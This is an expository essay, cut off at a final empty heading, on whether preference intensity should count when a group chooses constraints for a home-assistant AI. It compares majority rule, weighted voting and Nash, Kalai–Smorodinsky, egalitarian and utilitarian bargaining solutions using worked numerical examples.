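# Preference intensity as a reason to prefer bargaining or quadratic voting to majority rule for AI constraints

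## What a majority vote counts and what it leaves out

Preference intensity is how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. Under majority rule, each person has one equal vote on each question, and the option with more than half the votes wins. Intensity does not affect the result, because someone who would barely notice the difference has the same vote as someone whose life it would change. Political theorists have argued since the 1950s over whether this is a defect. Economists have proposed procedures that let intensity affect the outcome, including bargaining and quadratic voting. In quadratic voting, a person may cast several votes on one question but pays the square of the number cast.

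The same dispute arises over AI constraints, which are rules about what an AI system may or must not do. A constraint written in ordinary language can leave room for argument. For example, people could disagree about whether "never pass on recordings made in the home" covers written transcripts. A safety specification is an AI constraint stated precisely enough that an engineer can check mathematically whether a system complies. A specification for the recordings rule would have to define which data count as a recording and which transmissions count as passing it on, then require that no possible run of the system contain such a transmission. Somebody has to choose which constraints to adopt, whether ordinary rules or specifications, and the people who will live with the system may disagree.

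In Example A, 100 people use the same home-assistant AI and vote on whether to bar it from ever passing on recordings. Sixty mildly oppose this constraint because they like features that depend on the manufacturer hearing how its customers speak. Forty strongly support it because they do not want strangers listening to their households. Getting their way is worth 1 to each of the 60 and 3 to each of the 40. The numbers here and in Example B below are invented.

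The constraint fails by 60 votes to 40. The 60 voters who opposed it keep 1 unit each, or 60 in total, and the 40 who supported it forgo 3 each, or 120 in total. If the units are comparable, the group has given up twice what it kept. That is a large assumption, and whether it holds depends on what the 1 and the 3 measure.

### Rankings, scales and stakes

Ordinal information is the order in which a person ranks outcomes, and cardinal information is the relative size of the gaps between them. Suppose a voter is considering no constraint, a partial constraint that stops the assistant sending recordings to advertisers, and a full ban. She ranks the full ban first and no constraint last, which is ordinal information. If she adds that going from no constraint to the partial one matters three times as much to her as going from the partial one to a full ban, she has also given cardinal information.

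Utility is a numerical scale for recording this. Her utilities could be 0, 3 and 4, or 10, 40 and 50, since the first gap is three times the second in both cases. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If one rise in temperature is three times another in Celsius, it is also three times the other in Fahrenheit. The numbers 0, 1 and 100 would keep her ranking but give the wrong relative sizes for her gaps.

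A single yes-or-no question has only two outcomes, so each person's preferences have only one gap to measure. Because the unit is arbitrary, that gap can be 1, 3, or 300. Cardinal information about one person is meaningful only when there is a third outcome to measure the gap against. The 1 and the 3 in Example A therefore mean nothing until somebody makes an interpersonal comparison, a judgement on a common scale that one person gains or loses more than another.

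*Social Choice Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the formal version. In it, each person's welfare numbers, *W*, can be replaced by *aW* + *b*, with *a* positive, without losing information. If *a* can differ from person to person, the ratio between two of one person's gaps stays the same, but the ratio between two people's gaps can change. If everyone must share the same *a*, it becomes meaningful to claim that one person loses three times what another gains. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded much of the modern theory of collective choice, rejected this second assumption, writing in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Others have disputed this ever since.

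A person's stake in a decision is how much the outcome affects their interests, whether or not they feel strongly about it. One of the 60 might have a high stake in the recordings constraint but only a weak preference, because he doesn't know that an insurer would buy the recordings and raise his premium. In *Democratic Theory*, Hyland (1995) questions the assumption that members of a group whose fundamental interest is at stake will realise this and come to care intensely. A procedure that collects reports of intensity will therefore reflect people's stakes only to the extent that they know them.

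### May's theorem

In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952), the mathematician Kenneth May gave a much-cited formal argument for majority rule when a group chooses between two options. Each ballot is 1 for the first option, −1 for the second, or 0 for indifference. Majority rule adds the ballots and picks the first option if the sum is positive, picks the second if it is negative, and declares a tie if it is zero. In Example A, with 1 as a vote for the constraint, the sum is 40 − 60 = −20.

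May required a voting rule to give a definite result for every possible combination of ballots, and then to meet these conditions:

- Anonymity: if voters exchange ballots among themselves, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if some voters move towards an option that was winning or tied, and nobody else changes, that option wins outright.

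He proved that majority rule satisfies all of this and that no other voting rule does.

At 50 votes to 50, anonymity and neutrality force a tie. Neutrality requires that reversing every ballot reverse the result, but the reversed ballots are still 50 to 50, so anonymity requires the same result as before. Only a tie meets both requirements. For uneven votes, *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) has a proof by contradiction, given here with the numbers from Example A. Suppose a voting rule meets the conditions and still lets the constraint win or tie with 40 votes against 60. By anonymity and neutrality, rejection must then also win or tie whenever it has 40 votes against 60. If 20 people switch to rejection from there, it leads 60 to 40, and positive responsiveness makes it the sole winner. This contradicts the assumption that the constraint wins or ties with 40 votes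 against 60.

Every other voting rule violates at least one condition that majority rule meets, and Hansen (2009) gives some simple examples in *Kenneth O. May*. Counting one voter's ballot twice violates anonymity. Requiring two thirds of the votes for one option, with the other as the default, violates neutrality. Requiring unanimity for either option to win violates positive responsiveness, because one voter switching sides no longer breaks a 50–50 tie.

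Some of these departures have good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the presumption of innocence in a jury trial as a defensible breach of neutrality. A similar presumption in favour of safety could keep an AI constraint in place unless two thirds of the voters reject it. The recordings constraint would then survive Example A, since 60 votes fall short of two thirds. But it would also survive if its 40 supporters hardly cared, because a higher threshold protects minorities regardless of how strongly they feel.

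The ballots in May's theorem record no intensity, so the theorem has no bearing on whether a fair procedure must ignore it. Whether the 40 care three times as much as the 60 or a hundredth as much, they submit the same forty 1s. May's conditions govern how a procedure turns ballots into a result, and they apply only after somebody has decided what a ballot can record.

In *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, Goodin and List (2004) extended May's conditions to more than two options. If each voter names a single option, the conditions pick out plurality rule, under which the option with the most votes wins. If each voter may instead tick every option they find acceptable, the same conditions, with anonymity slightly strengthened, pick out approval voting, under which the option with the most ticks wins. Goodin and List concluded that the right way to count depends on the information the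 ballots collect, and they defended plurality rule only for societies that already use single-vote ballots. May's result should likewise be read as a defense of majority rule that is conditional on what the ballots collect.

The conditions also allow a count that includes intensity. Voters could write any number on their ballots, positive for the constraint and negative against it, with larger numbers for stronger preferences, and the constraint would pass if the sum were above zero. If voters exchange ballots, the sum stays the same. If all the signs flip, so does the result. If the sum is exactly zero and one person raises her number, the constraint passes. This procedure therefore meets all three conditions when they are applied to ballots that record intensity, and so would adding up the cubes of the numbers. It is a bad procedure in practice because everyone has a reason to exaggerate,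 but it doesn't treat voters unequally.

Hyland's reason for counting heads is practical. He writes that because intensities are so hard to register and add up, the number of votes is the only criterion available for comparing one group's preferences with another's. This defence is much weaker than the one people often draw from May, because it no longer holds if someone finds a workable way to collect information about intensity. Hyland also denies that political equality requires majority rule at all.

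Another argument for majority rule assumes that everyone's preferences are equally intense. If each voter gets a utility of 1 when the result matches their vote and 0 when it does not, majority rule leaves the fewest people disappointed and so produces the highest total utility. According to the Rae–Taylor theorem, it also gives each person the best chance of getting the result they favour, provided that everyone is equally likely in advance to favour either option.

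Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey dropped the assumption of equal utilities in 2010. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they found that total utility is then highest under a weighted majority, in which each person's vote counts in proportion to the difference the decision makes to their utility. (They call this difference the person's "stake", a narrower use of the word than the one above.) In Example A, the weights are 1 and 3, so the sum is 120 − 60 = 60 and the constraint passes. Someone who defends majority rule because it satisfies the most people to the greatest degree therefore has to abandon it in Example A, unless they refuse to compare the two groups' stakes.

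### A second example, with two constraints

Example B keeps the same 100 people and adds a second constraint, that the assistant never buys anything without asking first. The 60 oppose both constraints. Defeating the recordings constraint is again worth 1 to each of them, but they rely on the automatic shopping, so defeating the purchases constraint is worth 3. The 40 support both constraints. Adopting the recordings constraint is worth 3 to each of them, and adopting the purchases constraint is worth 1. We assume the two values add, so the result on one question does not change how much a person cares about the other. There are four possible results.

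| Constraints adopted | Each of the 60 gets | Each of the 40 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 0 |
| Recordings only | 3 | 3 |
| Purchases only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 4 |

Majority rule rejects each constraint by 60 votes to 40. Each of the 60 gets 4 and each of the 40 gets 0. A single vote on the four packages would end the same way, because 60 of the 100 people rank "neither" first. The two-thirds presumption in favour of constraints would only reverse the result. Both constraints would stand, and the 60 would lose even on the question that matters most to them.

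Unlike Example A, this example includes differences in intensity that can be measured without comparing people. Each of the 60 cares three times as much about purchases as about recordings, while each of the 40 cares three times as much about recordings as about purchases. Multiplying all of one person's numbers by ten would leave that person's ratio unchanged, so a procedure could use these ratios even if Arrow was right that comparisons between people are meaningless. Majority rule discards them too, because people vote on each question separately and indicate only which side they favor.

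The 40 are a small version of what Hyland calls a permanent minority, a group that loses across the whole range of decisions. Its members formally have the same chance as anyone else to influence each result, but they know that in practice they will influence none. One traditional remedy is vote-trading, which the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed. A minority that cares intensely about one question trades votes with a minority that cares intensely about another, and together they form a majority on both. This works when the opposing majority is a loose coalition whose members want different things. In Example B, the 60 vote as a block and already win both votes, so the 40 have nothing to offer them, and a move to the second row of the table would leave each of the 60 one unit worse off.

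## Dahl's intensity problem and the dispute over whether intensity should count

Chapter 4 of *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956; expanded edition 2006), by the political scientist Robert Dahl, is about a minority that cares a great deal and loses to a majority that hardly cares. Dahl was criticising a theory of government that he attributed to James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution. The theory is a compromise that treats adult citizens as political equals but limits what a majority may do, because an unchecked majority would tyrannise everyone else. Dahl reconstructed Madison's idea of tyranny as "every severe deprivation of a natural right". He objected that Madison and his followers never settled which rights are natural or how much deprivation counts as severe.

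Without an answer, nobody can tell from the theory which minorities deserve protection. One possible substitute is the strength of a minority's preference. A group that loses something it cares about deeply has a better claim to call itself oppressed than one that loses something it would barely miss.

### When counting heads and counting intensity disagree

Dahl compared several ways preferences can be distributed across a population. According to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of unsigned graduate-student notes on Dahl's book, one is a single peak, where most people cluster around one position and a majority can accept a policy near it. Another is a double peak, where two equal groups hold strong and opposing beliefs, as before the US Civil War. Dahl thought democracy could not survive a split like this. He also considered at length the case of an apathetic majority facing a minority with strong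 preferences.

The table below shows why that case is the hard one for majority rule. It uses the 60 and the 40 from Example A, varies how much each person gains by winning, and assumes the units are comparable.

| Gain to each of the 60 | Gain to each of the 40 | Total for the 60 | Total for the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 1 | 180 | 40 |
| 3 | 3 | 180 | 120 |
| 1 | 3 | 60 | 120 |

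In the first three rows, the 60 win whether one counts people or intensity. The third row may be dangerous, since 40 people lose something they care about strongly, but they would still lose if intensity counted. The method of counting changes the result only in the last row. There, the 40 win if each of them cares more than one and a half times as much as each of the 60, which is the ratio of 60 to 40. With 51 people against 49, the minority would need to care only about 4 per cent more, and with 90 against 10, more than nine times as much.

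Dahl thought that someone who accepts majority rule when both sides care about equally might find it intolerable when a bare majority slightly prefers one option and the minority very strongly prefers the other. "Indeed, probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation," he wrote. *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) quotes this passage to dispute it. It also quotes Henry Mayo, a democratic theorist who conceded in 1960 that letting the lukewarm overrule the passionate offends common sense. Mayo thought the case artificial, except perhaps where a minority is alienated or permanent. The exception covers the 40 in Example B, who lose both votes.

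To use intensity, somebody has to observe it, but nobody can directly observe another person's feeling, which Dahl called "sensate intensity". He therefore proposed to go by what people say about the strength of their views and what they do about them. Both can mislead. Kendall and Carey describe a man with his pay in his pocket who wants above everything to disappear and start again, but who goes home to his family out of duty. An observer who inferred his preferences from his behaviour would conclude that he preferred to go home.

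### Courts, the Senate and consensus

According to Wikisum's notes, Dahl found that neither judicial review nor the equal representation of states in the Senate solves the intensity problem, though Americans often credit both with protecting intense minorities.

The Senate does not solve the intensity problem. Each state has two senators whatever its population, so a voter in a small state has extra weight on every bill, including bills she doesn't care about. Equal representation helps an intense minority only if its members are concentrated in thinly populated states, and it helps apathetic people in those states just as much. Judicial review does not solve the problem either. A court decides whether a law conflicts with the constitution, and the answer need not depend on how strongly anyone feels about the law. If a constitution protected household privacy, the 40 in Example A would win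 in court even if they hardly cared.

Dahl concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule can solve the intensity problem (p. 119, according to the notes). The failure of two institutions is weak evidence for such a general claim. Neither institution has voters report how much they care, so a procedure that does might still do better. Quadratic voting is a later attempt at such a procedure.

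Dahl relied on social consensus instead. He thought most citizens and their representatives share certain basic values, and that before anyone votes, these values rule out most of the alternatives that would badly hurt a minority. If nearly everyone in Example A believed that a household's conversations are its own business, nobody would propose passing the recordings on, and the 40 would not need a special voting rule. Dahl thought the US Constitution had lasted because American society was already democratic, and that people who credit the Constitution for American democracy have cause and effect backwards.

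Even writers who thought such agreement necessary were unsure how much was needed, or on what. Prothro and Grigg (1960) discuss one who accepted that democracy rests on some consensus but doubted that anyone could specify its content. Some theorists wanted agreement on policy, and others only on the procedures for deciding policy. Agreement on procedures alone would not help the 40, who lose under a procedure that everyone accepts.

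Dahl also expected political competition to help. Krouse (1982) explains in *Polyarchy & Participation* that Dahl described existing democracies as "polyarchies", in which regular elections and constant rivalry between politicians force leaders to take account of many minorities. He called the result government by minorities, as opposed to dictatorship, which is government by a single minority. He thought that in the American version, any active and legitimate group had a good chance of a hearing at some stage. But a group can get a hearing and still lose, and it has to organise before it counts as active.

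According to Krouse, Dahl believed that support for democratic norms was strongest among a politically active minority and weakest among the inactive majority, some of whom had authoritarian leanings. On this view, the norms survived because their outnumbered supporters cared intensely and the others did not. This is a further difficulty for Dahl, because if he is right, the consensus that is supposed to make special protection for intense minorities unnecessary is partly the result of an intense minority getting its way. Krouse's own objection is that Dahl's theory places little value on wider participation and comes close to recommending apathy.

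### Kendall and Carey's reply

Kendall and Carey begin with two couples finishing dinner who could play bridge, go to the cinema, listen to chamber music on the radio, or sit and chat. Mr and Mrs Jones and Mrs Smith each have a preference but don't much care. Mr Smith, who is tired and has been listening to chamber music all afternoon, cares enormously that they sit and chat. Kendall and Carey write that some theorists find it obvious that he should have his way, because it is fairer and less likely to cause a quarrel. These theorists would give the same answer whether the other three agreed with one another or all wanted different things.

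The two situations differ more than this answer suggests. Suppose each of the other three gains 1 from their favourite activity and nothing from the rest. If all three want bridge, Mr Smith has to gain more than 3 from chatting for it to produce the largest total gain, but if they want three different things, he only has to gain more than 1. So his caring more than they do isn't enough reason to let him win, because it also matters how many people he has to outweigh.

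The example also works because the four know each other. They can see that Mr Smith is tired, and they will be there tomorrow if he sulks. Voters in a large country have no such information about each other. Pollsters can ask people whether they agree with a proposal strongly or mildly, but Kendall and Carey thought it highly doubtful that the answers measure intensity in terms a political system can use. They were concerned with cooperation, because they thought a system that fails to secure the cooperation available to it is unstable and defeats its own purposes. In Example A, a poll might find 40 people "strongly in favour" of the recordings constraint, but it would not show whether they would unplug the device, take the manufacturer to court or grumble and carry on.

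Kendall and Carey looked to representatives, rather than elections, to get each side to anticipate correctly how the other would react. They argued that surveys had shown ordinary voters could not express even their own real preferences through an election, so it was too much to ask them also to foresee how the result would affect other people's willingness to cooperate. They quote James Burnham, who defended the time that members of Congress seem to waste on chats with constituents, lunches with officials and cocktails with lobbyists, because this is how members come to feel the competing needs they have to reconcile. People who want a change and people who resist it plead their cases before what Kendall and Carey call a "jury" of those the issue does not affect.

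The 60 in Example A are close to being such a jury. They have little to lose, and some might give way once they had heard why the 40 mind so much. Kendall and Carey describe a way for a majority to learn how strongly a minority feels, but the majority is still free to ignore what it learns.

Kendall and Carey apply this standard to the Civil War. In his last speech to the Senate, in 1850, John C. Calhoun warned that the agitation over slavery would end in disunion. They conclude that the American system "probably rates an A+", since a well-made system can only provide the means for each side to anticipate the other. This is a low standard. Congress heard in good time how strongly slaveholders felt, but war came anyway, and enslaved people, who had by far the most at stake, had no representative there.

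### Intense minorities in ordinary elections

Dahl, Kendall and Carey all thought elections register intensity poorly. In *Frustrated Majorities* (2022), Seth Hill argues that candidates respond to it anyway. A voter who cares intensely about an issue is likely to choose a candidate based on it, while a voter with a mild preference may well choose for other reasons. A candidate can therefore be more certain of winning votes by siding with the intense group, and will sometimes do so even when that group is smaller.

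A simple calculation shows the mechanism, although Hill's model is more elaborate. Suppose the 100 people in Example A choose between a candidate who backs the recordings constraint and one who opposes it. Each of the 40 people who support the constraint has a 90 per cent chance of voting on this issue, and each of the 60 who oppose it has a 30 per cent chance. Those who vote on other issues split evenly. The candidate who backs the constraint expects 38 votes from the 40 supporters (36 who vote on the issue and half of the other four) and 21 from the 60 opponents (half of the 42 who vote on other issues). She wins by 59 to 41, although 60 of the 100 voters oppose her position on the constraint.

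Hill's chapter *Sketching a Theory of Intensity and Electoral Competition* sets out six assumptions, drawn from existing theories of elections, that exclude the usual explanations for a majority not getting its way. He finds that intensity and competition for votes can produce this result on their own. Showing that they did so in a particular case would require a separate investigation. Hill also adds new empirical evidence about political action. Voters who care intensely reveal it by volunteering, contributing money and speaking out, which gives politicians more reliable evidence than a poll answer. Money is a doubtful signal, though, because a rich donor gives up less with each dollar. Hill rejects the common inference that democracy has failed whenever a majority does not get what it wants, because a politician who represents her constituents well may sometimes side with the minority.

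In a 2023 review of Hill's book, Goidel, Davis and Gaddie guessed that most readers would not accept all of his conclusions, but praised him for unsettling their preconceptions. Hill's *Response to Kirby Goidel, Nicholas T. Davis, and Keith Gaddie's Review* restated his argument as a claim about what politicians will sometimes do even under majority elections.

Abstention can have a similar effect. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey, whose weighted majority rule came up earlier, point out in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that a 40 per cent minority with a lot at stake wins if enough of the indifferent majority stay at home. In Example A, the constraint passes if all 40 vote and fewer than 40 of the 60 do. Brighouse and Fleurbaey add that low turnout can leave out people with important interests, so it is an unreliable substitute for a rule that weights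 votes.

These effects weaken the contrast between counting heads and counting intensity, since real elections already do some of both. They help the 40 less if the users of an AI system vote directly on a constraint, because no candidate then has a reason to court them and they can win only if enough of the 60 do not vote.

### Reasons to count intensity

One reason to count intensity is welfare. If the units in Example A are comparable, adopting the constraint does twice as much good as rejecting it. Someone who doubts that the units are comparable can still object to majority rule in some cases. Brighouse and Fleurbaey show that a series of separate votes can produce a package of decisions that every voter likes less than the opposite package, which they call the paradox of the referenda.

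In a simple example, three people vote on three constraints. Each person strongly wants a different constraint and gains 3 if it passes. Each mildly opposes the other two and gains 1 for each of them that fails. Under majority rule, every constraint loses by two votes to one, and each person ends up with 2. If all three constraints had passed, each person would have had 3. Everyone would prefer that outcome, so we can judge the majority result worse without comparing one person's gains with another's. If votes counted in proportion to intensity, each constraint would pass by 3 to 2.

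Kendall and Carey complain that Dahl gives no ethical justification for abandoning majority rule when intensities differ, and appeals instead to the value of a stable system. A minority that loses something it cares about intensely may resist or leave, and the majority may end up worse off than if it had given way. If the 40 stop using the assistant, for instance, the manufacturer has less money to spend on the features the 60 like.

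However, a minority's power to cause trouble depends on more than how much it cares. A homeowner can throw the device out, but a tenant whose landlord installed it may have nowhere else to live. Brighouse and Fleurbaey make the same point about jobs, where quitting is hard, and about marriage, where they suggest that easier divorce has given women more say in decisions at home. The threat to leave helps people who can carry it out. A majority that counts intensity only to avoid trouble will make concessions to the homeowner and ignore the tenant, even if the tenant minds more.

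### Political equality and fanaticism

Opponents of counting intensity often begin from political equality. *Equality of power and fair public decision making* describes equal weight for each individual's opinion as what political theorists widely take to define democracy. Dahl moved closer to this position. Democracy Paradox's *Robert Dahl* (2019), a blog essay on his later book *On Political Equality*, quotes him as writing that "Majority rule is justified only as a means of achieving political equality." If the purpose of voting is equal influence, then giving each of the 40 three times the weight of each of the 60 defeats that purpose, however much good the constraint would do.

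This objection has much less force in Example B. Suppose each person has 4 units of weight and divides them honestly between the two constraints. The 60 put 1 each on recordings and 3 on purchases, and the 40 do the opposite. The recordings constraint passes by 120 to 60 and the purchases constraint fails by 180 to 40, so each of the 100 people gets 3. Since everyone has the same total weight, a defender of political equality would need a further argument that influence must be equal on each question separately. Example A has only one question, so extra weight for the 40 gives them more total weight than the others, and the objection applies in full.

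Another objection is that counting intensity rewards fanaticism. Some people care enormously about how strangers live, and a rule that adds up intensities gives them more power than it gives people with moderate views. It also gives campaigners a reason to inflame their supporters. If the 60 in Example A came to feel twice as strongly, each side would total 120, and any further anger would defeat the constraint, although nothing about the recordings or their uses had changed. Under majority rule, a campaigner gains nothing by making her supporters angrier unless it gets them to vote.

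Kendall and Carey rejected the view that intense preferences should get "the green light just because they are intense". They argued for considering intensity because doing so keeps people willing to cooperate, but this argument still gives some weight to intensity alone, since fanatics are often the quickest to stop cooperating. A better answer would give weight to strong preferences only when they rest on something important to the person.

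### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. They assess stakes by human flourishing, and they say explicitly that feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to earn extra power. A man who is furious about the recordings constraint, but who owns no assistant and visits nobody who has one, would have no weight because he has no stake.

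They answer the objection from political equality by arguing that equal votes do not always express equal respect. When stakes are plainly unequal, equal power disrespects the people it subjects to the will of those with less at stake. They add that no election has ever given everyone equal weight. In a town's elections, for example, residents have a weight of one and everyone else has a weight of zero. They treat individual rights as the extreme case, in which a person alone decides what she thinks because only she has a stake in it. For national elections they accept one person, one vote, because citizens' stakes are roughly equal.

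Their theorem is more general than the earlier utility version. Let *I* measure how well a person's interests fare under an option, and let *f* be a function that rises more slowly as *I* grows, so that a gain to someone badly off counts for more than the same gain to someone well off. In a vote between *x* and *y*, each person's weight is the absolute difference between *f*(*I*(*x*)) and *f*(*I*(*y*)). If everyone votes for the option that better serves their interests, *x* wins exactly when the total weight of those who gain from it exceeds the total weight of those who lose, that is, when the sum of *f*(*I*) is higher under *x*.

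Suppose *f* is the square root, and an option would raise a rich person's interests from 100 to 121 and lower a poor person's from 4 to 1. The rich person's square root rises from 10 to 11 and the poor person's falls from 2 to 1, so the two people have equal weight, although the rich person's gain is seven times the poor person's loss.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote is still useful when the stakes are already known, because officials may know roughly how much a decision matters to a group without knowing which option its members favour. Voters also gain nothing by exaggerating, since somebody else has fixed the weights in advance, which is an advantage over asking people to report their own intensity. But somebody then has to judge other people's interests, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that this requires a theory of social justice, on which voters may disagree as much as they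 do about the original question. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, agree that votes can have unequal weights, but they argue that this way of setting them faces serious objections and defend a rival criterion based on personal autonomy.

Stakes and intensity differ most seriously when people have learned to expect little. In a variant of Example A, 60 people oppose the recordings constraint and 40 support it, all with an intensity of 1. Ten of the supporters are domestic workers whose employers could dismiss them over something the assistant recorded. They have worked under observation for years and no longer expect anything else, so they report the same mild preference as everyone else, even though their stake is 9 and everyone else's is 1. The constraint fails by 60 to 40 whether one counts votes or adds up intensities, but it passes by 120 to 60 when votes are weighted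 by stakes.

This is the problem of adaptive preferences, in which people adjust their wishes to what they think they can get. A procedure that relies on reported intensity will tend to give such people too little weight, because the worse their situation has been, the less they may ask for. Weighting by stakes corrects for this only if they still vote for what serves their interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention women who expressly support decisions that confirm their own subordination, and call such cases particularly difficult. If the ten domestic workers had come to oppose the constraint, perhaps out of loyalty to their employers, the stakes-weighted vote would be 150 against and 30 in favour, and the workers' extra votes would help defeat a rule that protects them.

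## Bargaining solutions and the comparison of intensities between people

Under majority rule, the 60 in Example B have no reason to bargain with the 40. Bargaining theory instead assumes that an agreement needs everyone's consent, so the 60 must give the 40 a reason to agree. They can do this with the least sacrifice by compromising on the question that the 40 care about most. Economists have proposed several rules for choosing a fair agreement, called bargaining solutions. Some of these rules compare one person's intensity with another's, while others use intensity without comparing it between people.

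### Nash's bargaining problem

John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, described a bargain between two people using a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every pair of utilities they could reach by agreement. The disagreement point is the pair they get if they fail to agree.

Nash used a kind of utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had introduced a few years earlier, which uses a person's choices among gambles to measure the gaps between her outcomes. On this scale, the voter who rated no constraint, a partial constraint and a full ban at 0, 3 and 4 is indifferent between the partial constraint for certain and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of the full ban and a 25 per cent chance of no constraint. Her choices fix the ratio between her gaps, but the zero and the unit are still arbitrary. Nash set each person's zero at the disagreement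 point, which left only the units to choose.

He then laid down conditions for a fair rule:

- Efficiency: the rule never picks an agreement if another feasible one is better for both people.
- Symmetry: if the feasible set stays the same when the two people swap places, they get equal utilities.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the rule picks an agreement and somebody then removes other agreements from the set, the rule still picks the same one.

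Later writers add the condition of scale invariance, which Nash built into his definition of utility. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by the same positive constant must not change which agreement the rule picks. *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) traces this condition to the view that it is meaningless to say "Sarah received more utility than Jordi did". It suggests testing a rule by halving the unit of utility for one person. If the rule then picks a different agreement, it was relying on a comparison between people.

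Nash proved that the only rule meeting all these conditions picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two people's gains over the disagreement point. To prove this, we can choose units so that this agreement gives each person a gain of 1. No feasible pair of gains can then add up to more than 2. If one did, a gamble with a small chance of that pair and otherwise (1, 1) would also be feasible, and its product would be above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetric square in which no pair adds up to more than 2. Symmetry and efficiency require the rule to choose (1, 1) from the square. By independence, it must also choose (1, 1) from the original set, and scale invariance lets us return to the original units.

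Nash's main example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who own nine small objects and have no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, so the sum would rise from 17 to 18 but the product would fall to 56. Nash tells the reader to regard the units as arbitrary, so the larger sum is not a reason to prefer that trade. Tripling Jack's numbers would describe the same preferences, but the ball would then be worth 3 to him, and giving it to him would raise the sum.

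With more than two people, the Nash solution maximises the product of everyone's gains. Nash assumed that bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. None of this is true of 100 strangers with the same home assistant, so for them the solution is better read as advice to an arbitrator than as a prediction of what they would agree to.

### Example A under five rules

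A yes-or-no vote leaves no room for compromise, so let the recordings constraint have a strictness *s* between 0 and 1, where the assistant may pass on anything at *s* = 0 and nothing at *s* = 1. *s* could be the share of recordings that must stay in the home, or the probability that the full ban applies. Each of the 60 gets 1 − *s* and each of the 40 gets 3*s*. If they fail to agree, everyone gets 0, perhaps because the manufacturer would withdraw the features that the 60 like and still sell the recordings.

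The Nash solution maximises (1 − *s*)^60 × (3*s*)^40. The same *s* maximises the logarithm of this product, which is 60 log(1 − *s*) + 40 log *s* + 40 log 3. The last term is a constant, so the 3 does not affect the answer. The maximum is where 60/(1 − *s*) = 40/*s*, which gives *s* = 0.4.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule. Everyone gets the same fraction of the most they could get from any agreement the others would accept, and that fraction is as large as possible. The maximum is 1 for each of the 60 and 3 for each of the 40. The fractions are equal when 1 − *s* = 3*s*/3, so *s* = 0.5.

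The egalitarian solution, which goes back to Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), gives everyone the same gain over the disagreement point and makes that gain as large as possible. Here 1 − *s* = 3*s*, so *s* = 0.25. The utilitarian solution maximises the sum of the gains, 60(1 − *s*) + 120*s* = 60 + 60*s*, which is largest at *s* = 1.

The next table repeats the calculation for a minority that cares much less or much more.

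| Rule | *s* if winning is worth 0.3 to each of the 40 | *s* if it is worth 3 | *s* if it is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Egalitarian | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Nash | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Utilitarian | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give the 40 some protection, but the amount doesn't change if they care a hundred times more or less. Only the utilitarian solution gives the 40 more weight as they care more, which is what people who worry about intense minorities usually want. The egalitarian solution also compares intensities between the two groups, but it gives the 40 less as they care more, because a slight constraint is then enough to make their gain equal to everyone else's.

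The two solutions also respond differently to the number of people on each side. With 10 supporters and 90 opponents, the Nash solution falls to 0.1, because each person contributes one factor to the product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution stays at 0.5, and would stay there even with a single supporter, which makes it hard to defend as a replacement for voting in a large group. In Example A, the Nash solution gives the full ban the same 40 per cent chance it would have if we drew one of the 100 names at random and let that person decide.

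So far, each person's gain has been proportional to strictness, so a scale-invariant rule has had no information about intensity to use. If each of the 40 instead gets 3√*s*, a quarter of the full strictness gives them half of what they want. The Nash solution falls to 0.25 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about 0.38. Both rules respond to the size of one gap relative to another for the same person. They give less strictness to people who are easily satisfied, although each of the 40 now gets 1.5 under the Nash solution instead of 1.2.

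Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, contrasts these two rules, which treat the units of utility as arbitrary, with the egalitarian and utilitarian rules, which need a common scale. He offers a moral reading of scale invariance for people dividing a resource, in which a person's share should not depend on how strongly the other side wants the resource, because it would be unfair to take advantage of somebody who happens to want it less. In Example A, the 60 should therefore not lose ground merely because the recording features are a minor convenience to them. But the same principle gives a family afraid of being overheard no stronger claim than a family that finds the idea slightly distasteful, so people who accept Dahl's worry about intense minorities will reject the principle.

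Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, gave a test that connects the two approaches. An outcome is acceptable if people's utilities can be rescaled so that it is both equitable and efficient, in the sense of maximising the total. In Example A, halving the utilities of the 40 gives each of them 1.5*s*. At *s* = 0.4, everyone then gets 0.6. The total is 60 at every level of strictness, so no other agreement has a larger total. The Nash solution therefore gives the result that an egalitarian would choose if each of the 40 cared one and a half times as much as each of the 60. That figure is the ratio of the group sizes, 60 to 40, and doesn't measure how much anyone actually cares.

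### Nash against Kalai and Smorodinsky

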